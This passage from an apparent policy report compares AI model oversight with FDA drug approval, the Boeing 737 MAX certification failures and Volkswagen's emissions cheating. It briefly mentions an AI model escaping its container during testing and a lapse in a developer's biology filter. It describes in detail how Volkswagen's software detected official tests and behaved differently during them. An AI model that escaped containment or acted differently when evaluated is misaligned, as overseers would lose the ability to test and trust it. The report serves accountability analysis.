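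Anthropic conceded the main point when it replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It added that its responsibility starts in training, that it may hold back even when this is costly, and that it had delayed training one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A slower release schedule reduces the risk from outside users, but not the risk from a model that escapes its container during a test. It may also lengthen the time in which only the developer's staff can study the model.

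Some of the people Mills spoke to would keep the most capable models inside the companies permanently and sell the models' results through products for business, science and mathematics. This would make it harder for criminals to misuse the models directly, but it would also give the companies sole use of the most capable systems.

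## How do drug regulators test what a company says?

Drug companies, like AI developers, test their own products. But in the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined the evidence, down to the results for individual patients, and agreed that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. Researchers have compared the FDA's files with what doctors and investors could read about the same drugs and found that much of the bad news in the files had not been made public.

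### From animal tests to approval

The antidepressant vilazodone, which the FDA approved in January 2011, took a typical route to approval. Before testing a new drug in people, a company must apply to the FDA. The application covers the animal tests, the manufacturing, the plan for the first trial, any earlier research in people and the doctors who will run the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and an ethics committee must also approve the trial. The FDA offers advice on designing trials, but companies do not have to take it.

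In phase 1, 20 to 80 healthy volunteers take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose and the common side effects, according to PharmaNewsIntel. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it. Researchers first look for signs that it works, then for the best dose, as RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations* explains. Phase 3 has 300 to 3,000 participants and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. It supplies most of the safety data, and only 25–30% of drugs get past it, according to MedShadow, which attributes its figures to the FDA.

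The company then applies for approval. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. FDA statisticians rerun analyses on the raw data, and inspectors visit some of the clinics to compare patients' records with what the company submitted. If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a *complete response letter*, a rejection that lists the deficiencies, and the company can try again. Between 2018 and 2022, the FDA sent one for 37% of drugs and biologics, according to an Avalere Health analysis reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

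Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found seven short placebo-controlled trials in the FDA's file on the antidepressant vilazodone. The drug beat the placebo in two trials, with 877 patients in total, but not in the other five, with 2,050. The FDA, which traditionally asks for two convincing trials, approved the drug.

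A useless drug would rarely succeed in two of seven trials, even though that record sounds poor. If each trial had a 2.5% chance of a false success, a useless drug would succeed in two or more of the seven about 1% of the time. Someone who knew only of the two successes would put that chance below 0.1%, because the calculation depends on the total number of trials.

### What makes the evidence checkable

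The company designs, pays for and runs the trials, often through contractors. The FDA does not repeat them, but it sets conditions that stop a company from choosing among its results afterwards, as Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) explain in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*.

- The company must register every trial that it intends to use in support of its application, so it cannot quietly drop a failed one.
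- Before the trial, the company fixes its method of analysis and its *primary endpoint*, the main outcome by which the FDA will judge the result. Without this rule, a company could measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and have a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result (1 − 0.95²⁰).
- The company hands over the raw data as well as its own summary.
- Lying to the FDA is a crime that can bring up to five years in prison. The FDA can also withdraw an approval, stop reviewing a company's applications or ban people from the industry.

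AI developers rarely make public commitments like this, so Meta, for example, could try many private variants of Llama 4 before choosing one to advertise.

FDA inspectors found fabricated data in a safety trial of Ketek, an antibiotic made by Aventis. The company had run the trial, with about 24,000 patients, because earlier trials had left doubts about rare liver damage. One of the trial's busiest doctors, who had enrolled about 400 people, had made up data, and a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison. But the FDA did not tell its outside advisers about the trial's problems before they voted in favor of the drug in 2003. The inspector general of the FDA's parent department estimated that the agency had inspected only about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005, so most doctors running trials faced the possibility of an inspection but did not have one.

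### The rule of three

An honest trial can still miss a serious harm if the harm is rare. The bound on failed attempts to get dangerous help from an AI model also applies to a trial in which none of *n* people suffers a particular harm, provided their reactions are independent. At 95% confidence, the rate of harm *p* could be as high as the value that leaves a 5% chance of such a clean trial:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

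Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, by what statisticians call the *rule of three*. A harm that affects 1 person in 10,000 would probably not appear in a group that size, since the chance of seeing no cases is 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 74%. About 30,000 people would have to take the drug for a 95% chance of at least one case.

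The rule also explains why companies expose people to a new drug in steps. The table covers each phase separately, for the case where everyone in the phase takes the drug and no one has a serious reaction.

| People without a serious reaction | Highest plausible rate | Next group to take the drug | People harmed at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in phase 1 | 3.7% | 300 in phase 2 | 11 |
| 300 in phase 2 | 1% | 3,000 in phase 3 | 30 |
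| 3,000 in phase 3 | 0.1% | 1 million after approval | 1,000 |

Each step limits how many people the next one could harm. A company that gave a drug to a million patients straight after phase 1 could harm about 37,000 of them before anyone had reason to expect it. The last row shows why monitoring has to continue after approval.

No clinical trial of a practical size can measure a risk of about one in a million. About 22,000 people received Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in its main trial, and one of them developed an unusual blood clot. That single case was not enough to implicate the vaccine, because people sometimes develop clots anyway. In April 2021, after about 6.8 million doses, US health agencies had reports of six cases of a rare clotting disorder and recommended pausing the vaccine's use.

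### What doctors could read

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own claims, given the record of self-checking in other industries. Antidepressants are one of the few cases where researchers have measured the problem.

In 2008, Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to the journal articles on those trials. They obtained some of the reviews through freedom of information requests, and wrote to the company when they could not find an article. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals did not publish 22 of these, published 11 as if they were positive, and published 3 in line with the FDA's judgment.

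A doctor who read every article would therefore have seen 51 trials, 94% of them reported as positive, when the true share across all the trials was 51%. The 11 misleading articles covered trials in which the drug had failed on the primary endpoint. Nine left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to another result. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the journals made the drugs look about a third more effective than they were.

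Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing results or journals had rejected them. Either way, doctors who relied on the journals did not see those results. The FDA had seen all 74 trials and was not misled, which shows that a regulator can have accurate information about a product that its users lack.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* covers a larger set of 105 trials, including the same 74. The FDA had judged 52 of the 105 negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these, but 10 of the articles made the result look positive by omitting or switching outcomes. Another five reported the main result correctly but still concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked. Only 10 of the 52 trials were published without either distortion.

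Journals reported trials of newer drugs more accurately. Turner and colleagues repeated their study in 2022 with 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The study found no bias for the two newest drugs. Vilazodone had the worst record, with all five of its failed trials unpublished.

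New rules probably explain part of the improvement. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register trials and report results publicly. Turner and colleagues think that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought about much of the change anyway. Enforcement of the law cannot have contributed much, because by 2022 the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for missing results. The study is small, covers only one type of drug and does not examine side effects.

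### What investors could read

When the FDA rejects a drug, the company decides how to announce it. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, compared these announcements with the FDA's rejection letters. Lurie worked at the FDA, so the team could read the letters, which were not public. For each of the 61 applications that the FDA initially rejected between August 2008 and June 2013, they split the letter into separate statements and looked for each one in the company's press release.

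Companies' press releases reflected 93 of the 687 reasons the FDA gave in its letters, or about 14%, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*. BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015) reported that companies issued no press release for 18% of the letters, and that for another 21%, the press release matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters mentioned a higher death rate among people who took the drug, but only one of the press releases did.

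The 14% on its own could be misleading, because nobody expects a press release to list every technical fault, but companies were no more open about the faults that mattered most. They left out 85% of the FDA's concerns about safety and effectiveness, and when the FDA wanted a new trial, they failed to mention it about 40% of the time, according to the FDA. Lurie and colleagues could measure these omissions because a regulator had written its own account of the same evidence, and few AI system cards have a similar account to be compared with.

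An FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters in 2010, but the industry objected and the agency did not act. It published about 200 in July 2025, all for drugs it had since approved. In September the FDA added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly, with the company's name but without trade secrets.

This gave companies a reason to be more careful. In *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026), the law firm Debevoise warned clients that investors could compare a company's statements with the FDA's reasons and cite any discrepancies in court. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published its own rejection letter alongside its announcement, according to BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. The company's chief executive called the FDA's policy "a new standard". One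 company's conduct is weak evidence of a general change, and nobody seems to have repeated Lurie's comparison since the letters became public.

Companies also had reasonable complaints. A law firm acting for an unnamed drugmaker petitioned the FDA to involve companies more and to remove confidential material properly, citing letters that still contained some. Capricor complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted its data, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). The FDA's account is not necessarily right, but publishing it at least lets experts judge the dispute. A lawyer quoted by RAPS also said that the agency's own regulations forbid it to reveal that an unapproved application exists.

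The FDA stopped publishing letters in April 2026, after the petition, and resumed on July 10 with 14 letters (Fierce Biotech, 2026). The government planned to propose a rule in October to give the policy a firmer legal basis (BioCentury, *FDA to shore up legal basis for CRL disclosures*, 2026). By November 12 the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, 2026). When disclosure is left to an agency's discretion, the agency can end it as quickly as a company could.

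### Gated drugs and early approvals

The FDA restricts access to some drugs that are too dangerous for ordinary sale but too useful to ban. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies around 1960, mostly in Europe. Since 1998, American doctors have been able to prescribe it under a restricted distribution program. Doctors, pharmacies and patients must all enroll, and patients who could become pregnant need regular pregnancy tests. The manufacturer runs the program, but the FDA must approve its rules and can demand changes. Anthropic, by contrast, writes most of its own rules for access to Mythos.

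*Expanded access* lets seriously ill patients take an experimental drug outside a trial when they have no good alternative. The FDA allows about 99% of requests, but it cannot force a company to supply the drug.

*Accelerated approval*, which began in 1992, is closer to a staged release. The FDA approves a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumor, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Patients may get a drug that works years earlier, but a company already selling a drug may have little reason to hurry with a trial that could end its sales. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, stayed on the market for about four years after its confirmatory trial failed in 2019.

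The worst known case is Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted failure. In later data, the high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. The FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway under the accelerated rules, because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Three advisers resigned in protest. A congressional investigation later found that FDA staff had worked unusually closely with Biogen and had prepared a joint briefing document with the company for the advisers. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 without finishing the confirmatory trial.

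The FDA had all of Biogen's data, and its own statistical reviewers had objected. The weakness was in how the agency weighed the evidence and how close it had become to the company, so better access to evidence would not have helped. Since 2022 the FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. That would address the delay, but it would not stop the agency from overruling its advisers.

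### Monitoring, and what Vioxx showed

After approval, companies must send the FDA reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days, and doctors and patients can send in their own. The FDA also searches insurance and medical records through a system called Sentinel. Individual reports work best for harms that are otherwise very rare, like the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. They are much worse at revealing an increase in a common condition, because a doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has no particular reason to suspect a painkiller.

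Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999, caused harm of this kind. In a trial of about 8,000 people, published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than those on an older drug, naproxen. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen had protected the patients who took it. The journal article reported 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, but left out 3 more on Vioxx, which the FDA knew about. Merck and the FDA then spent more than a year negotiating over a warning, which was added to the label in April 2002.

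Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial of about 2,600 people found 46 heart attacks, strokes and similar events among those taking the drug and 26 among those taking a placebo. By then about 20 million Americans had taken Vioxx. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

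The rule of three applies to harms that never appear in a trial, so it would not have helped with Vioxx, where heart attacks did appear. Merck's explanation for them was plausible enough to delay action. A placebo-controlled trial could have tested that explanation years earlier. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA the power to order such studies and to require new warnings, which it lacked when it was negotiating with Merck.

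Regulators need staff to use these powers. The FDA had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026).

### The cost of waiting

All this checking takes time, and the delay harms patients when the drug turns out to work. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, more than 800 people it would have saved die during a 10-month review, and many more die during the years of trials before it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the tougher rules Congress had passed in 1962 greatly reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Critics add that the FDA is biased towards caution because the victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, while people who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that it would have saved them.

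Defenders of the rules point to thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for better safety data in 1960 and 1961, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. Defenders also argue that without required trials, doctors would not know which drugs work, so some of the drugs that reached patients sooner would be useless. Turner's results support this argument, since doctors who read only the journals would have had the wrong idea about half the trials.

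The best evidence is about how fast drug reviews should be, not whether to require them. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for meeting review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. That suggests the old pace was too slow. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data. The fees also make the agency partly dependent on the companies it regulates. The current fee program expires in September 2027, according to Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, so Congress will soon have to decide whether to renew it.

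In June 2025 the FDA went much further and began offering selected companies a decision in one or two months. The program did not guarantee approval, and the FDA rejected Disc Medicine's drug after a shortened review. The American Action Forum was concerned about how much discretion the FDA had in running the program, and according to Liu, the agency had quietly shelved it by November 2026. Proposals for drug-style approval of AI models face a sharper version of this conflict between speed and care, because under a standard 10-month review, a model submitted on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would still be waiting for a decision.

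## How are aircraft certified, and what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design, the factory and each finished aircraft. Like the FDA, the FAA relies on the manufacturer's tests, but unlike the FDA, it also lets the manufacturer's employees make many of the official findings. Flying has become very safe under this arrangement. But the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of them crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

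### From design to delivery

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the *certification basis*, the list of rules the design must meet. The FAA can add special conditions for features the existing rules do not cover, and the two sides settle difficult points in documents called issue papers. A new version of an old aircraft can follow many of the older rules for its unchanged parts. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967.

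The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which explain how it will show that the design meets each rule. Its engineers work out what would happen if each system failed, and the worst effect determines how often the failure is allowed to occur.

| Class of failure | Worst effect | Highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
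| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

No flight test could confirm the last figure, because by the rule of three that would take three billion flight hours without a failure. The test program for the 737 MAX 10, the longest version of the MAX, had a little over 2,000 hours (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Engineers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent sensors will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Under the rules, there must also be no single fault that can cause a catastrophe, however rare that fault is. All of this depends on engineers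 first putting the failure in the right class.

The manufacturer tests parts on the ground and then flies the aircraft. Once the FAA has examined the technical data, it issues a type inspection authorization, which allows its own pilots to take part in the certification flights, according to AviTrader's *FAA approves Boeing’s 737 MAX 10 for certification flight tests*. The flights are done in phases, and Boeing needed the FAA's permission to start the second phase for the MAX 10, according to Aviation News' *Boeing 737 MAX 10 Advances to Next FAA Flight-Test Phase* (2026). The analysis can take longer than the flying. For example, Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026) reported that the system safety assessments were only 32% complete when flight testing finished.

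If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a *type certificate* for the design. A production certificate covers the factory, and each aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate before delivery. In November 2026, Boeing had a certified design for the MAX 10 and permission to build 737s at its factory in Everett, Washington, but it still had to pass an FAA audit before delivering any from the new production line there (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

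### Boeing employees who represent the FAA

Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, a manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees who make findings on the agency's behalf. These employees have a conflict of interest, much like auditors paid by the companies they audit. The FAA chooses which work to delegate and can take it back.

The FAA delegates certification work because it has too few staff to do it all, and because the engineers who know most about a new system usually work for the company that designed it. In March 2019, Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. By November 2016, four months before it certified the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

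That count comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the fullest public account of the case. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and harshly criticized both Boeing and the FAA. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, includes Boeing's replies and quotes several official investigations.

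Pressure can also affect work that the FAA keeps for itself. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the wings of its 787 from lightning. Boeing had already started making wings without the foil. It appealed, and a week later FAA managers overruled the specialists. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much.

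### How far from an airport?

Aviation's clearest example of staged release is *extended twin-engine operations*, or ETOPS. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport in case an engine failed. Jet engines proved much more reliable than the piston engines the rule was written for, so the FAA began to allow 120 minutes in 1985, 180 minutes in 1988, and longer in 2007. Each extension depends on how often the aircraft's type of engine has shut down in flight, across every airline that uses it.

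Suppose each of an aircraft's two engines shuts down *r* times per hour and the nearest airport is *T* hours away. The chance that one engine stops in a given hour is 2*r*, and the chance that the other stops before the aircraft can land is about *rT*. The risk of losing both is therefore about 2*r*²*T* per flight hour. The table applies this formula to the FAA's limits.

| Permitted time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Double failures per billion flight hours |
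|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 |

Aircraft at the last step can fly almost three times as far from an airport as those at the first, with about a ninth of the calculated risk. The risk formula assumes that the engines fail independently. A mechanic could make the same mistake on both engines, so ETOPS rules limit when one person may work on both during the same maintenance visit.

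An airline normally had to spend a year flying under the 120-minute limit before the FAA would allow it 180. The FAA made an exception for the Boeing 777, allowing it 180 minutes from its first day of service in 1995 because Boeing had done extra testing. In both cases, the airline and the manufacturer knew the required engine shutdown rate in advance. OpenAI never set a comparable condition for releasing the next version of GPT-2.

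### Admitting mistakes

Accidents are too rare to reveal every danger, so regulators also want to hear about near misses. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight misunderstood how low they could safely descend and hit a mountain near Washington, DC, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. They told their airline, which warned only its own pilots.

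In 1976 the FAA set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, is independent of the FAA and often criticizes it. The NTSB cannot fine anyone or write rules, and lawyers cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide information from it. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations into the two MAX crashes, with the NTSB's help.

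### An addition to Speed Trim

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 so it could quickly compete with a more efficient aircraft from Airbus. The 737 sits close to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward. In some steep maneuvers, this placement pushed the nose up and made the pilot's controls feel too light to meet certification rules.

Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without any action by the pilots, who might not know it was happening.

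Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if that training was required. According to minutes of a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees worried that if they emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing feature. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

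Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the system's existence, but Boeing's description seems to have affected how closely the FAA examined it. Boeing and the FAA produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, none specifically about MCAS. A review by US and foreign aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), concluded that a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' main control over the nose.

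### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

In the original design, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed in maneuvers that airline passengers would rarely experience. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly.

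JATR found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted under them, to describe the expanded MCAS. These documents included a preliminary safety assessment. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the change many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version working on test flights. Both accounts can be true, because different groups within the FAA had heard about different parts of the system. The FAA had originally kept the authority to approve both safety assessments that covered MCAS, but it delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before certification.

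The redesigned MCAS still relied on one angle-of-attack (AOA) sensor at a time, although every MAX had two. These sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. A Boeing engineer who also represented the FAA asked in December 2015, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures?" Boeing's earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, acted only once per activation and stopped when the pilot pulled back on the controls.

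Boeing could use one sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", not catastrophic. That rating depended on pilots recognizing the problem and responding within about four seconds, as FAA guidance assumed they would for a similar fault. JATR found no studies to support this assumption. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. The NTSB found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond while a failed sensor was setting off several other alarms.

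### What pilots knew

On March 30, 2016, Boeing's managers approved the more powerful MCAS at about 8 a.m. At 11:16 a.m., Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed, unaware of the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it. Boeing was therefore counting on pilots to deal quickly with a system that their manuals no longer described.

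On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The captain did not mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew, who countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea. All 189 people on board died.

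Neither Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the crash nor the FAA's emergency order the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on November 10. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX soon after takeoff. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, but they could not move it by hand at that speed and apparently switched the power back on. The crash killed all 157 people on board. American and French investigators later agreed that MCAS was a cause, but complained that Ethiopia's final report had neglected the crew's mistakes, such as leaving the engines at high power.

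### Lies, old documents and a weak regulator

The evidence of deliberate deception is narrower than many accounts suggest. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who set training requirements. One of them, Forkner, had discovered in a simulator in November 2016 that MCAS worked at low speed, and he told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Neither pilot corrected the record. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted Forkner in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed. In November 2025 a judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request. If the two pilots had told the truth, airline crews would probably have learned about MCAS earlier, but the system would still have relied on one sensor.

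The outdated documents may have mattered more. An engineer's accurate assessment can become wrong within a year, without anyone lying, because the design has changed. AI developers face the same problem when they test one version of a model and release another, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and the virology test.

The FAA's failures are the most worrying because they would have remained even if Boeing had been honest and submitted perfect paperwork. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how it had certified MCAS. According to the House committee, the FAA's draft report identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances", meaning that, in the FAA's view, Boeing had followed the rules. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it was not fixed. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing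 worked on new software. It grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### What Boeing has regained

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020 with an MCAS that compares readings from both sensors and activates only once per event. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them. Under the Act, the FAA may not delegate a safety assessment until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave, and companies face penalties for pressuring employees who represent the agency.

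The smaller MAX 7, whose approval took almost a decade, was the next test of the FAA's new approach. The FAA (2026) said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilthe alerts pilots receive. Ryan reports that the MAX 10, which the FAA approved in October 2026, was the first commercial aircraft certified under the law's full requirements. But Congress had already relaxed one of them, allowing both models to keep an older alerting system in return for other improvements. Airlines have until October 2029 to add protection against false sensor readings to the MAXs they already fly.

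Certifying a design does not guarantee that the factory will follow it. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing's workers had removed four bolts to make a repair, had not replaced them and had left no record of opening the panel. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision and criticized the FAA's oversight. The FAA limited how many MAXs Boeing could build each month, and has since lifted some of its production caps, according to Semafor.

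Boeing has regained its authority to issue airworthiness certificates, which it lost for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, though it kept its ODA unit throughout. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. Over eight months, Boeing and the FAA found comparable production quality, according to the FAA (2026), so from July 20, 2026, Boeing could again issue certificates for every MAX and 787.

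Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test whether Boeing's inspectors were more lenient than the FAA's. But the FAA's announcement gave no figures, and the two groups could also agree because both missed the same faults. The bolts missing in 2024, for example, were hidden behind a cabin wall panel. The FAA still has inspectors in Boeing's factories, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for only three years.

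### The safety record

Arnold Barnett of MIT calculated that the risk of dying on an airline flight was about 1 in 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, down from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The newer figure includes both MAX crashes. Certification doesn't explain all of the improvement, since training, air traffic control and maintenance also got better, but a system that regularly approved dangerous aircraft could not have produced this record.

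However, the average is a poor guide to the risk of a new design. When regulators grounded the MAX, it was making about 8,600 flights a week. Even if it had flown that often from its first week of service, it would have made only about 810,000 flights. Two flights crashed, killing everyone on board, so passengers' risk of death was at least 1 in 405,000 per flight, close to the average 50 years earlier. Two crashes are too few to calculate a precise rate, but nothing in the FAA's certificate had indicated to passengers that the MAX was riskier than older aircraft.

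Aviation corrects mistakes like this partly because nobody can hide an airliner crash and flight recorders usually help investigators find the cause. Failures of AI safeguards, such as the lapse in Anthropic's biology filter, can be much harder to notice.

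## How have tests and audits been gamed, and what stopped it?

The 737 MAX's certification failed mostly because of error and weak oversight, but other companies have got past official checks by cheating or staying silent. Volkswagen wrote software that kept its diesel cars' emissions low only during laboratory tests. The self-driving car company Cruise omitted the worst part of a crash from its reports to a regulator. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat hired auditors who understated their pollution. The truth came out when someone else took measurements or watched the complete recording of the crash instead of relying on the company's account.

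### Volkswagen's two calibrations

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, it must show that the exhaust meets Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits. California also has its own regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB). When Volkswagen launched its new diesels in 2008, the official test took place in a laboratory. The car's wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds for about half an hour and instruments analyzed the exhaust. A fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also means engineers know exactly what a test looks like.

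According to the EPA's notice of violation, software in the engine's computer used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and the time since the engine started to detect a test. A car on rollers needs no steering, for example. Contag and colleagues, who took the software apart for *How They Did It* (2017), found that it compared the distance covered with stored curves for the official tests. While the car stayed close to a curve, the emissions controls worked fully. Once it strayed, the software switched to settings that made the controls do much less. This saved fuel or the urea solution that some of the cars needed to clean their exhaust, and it spared expensive parts.

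The equipment that exposed Volkswagen was developed in response to an earlier scandal. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines settled claims that their engines ran cleaner in tests than on the highway. Engineers at West Virginia University (WVU) then developed portable equipment for testing trucks on the road. In 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, began planning similar tests of diesel cars. The ICCT expected that strict American limits had produced clean diesels, and it wanted to show European regulators that this was possible. The WVU team proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

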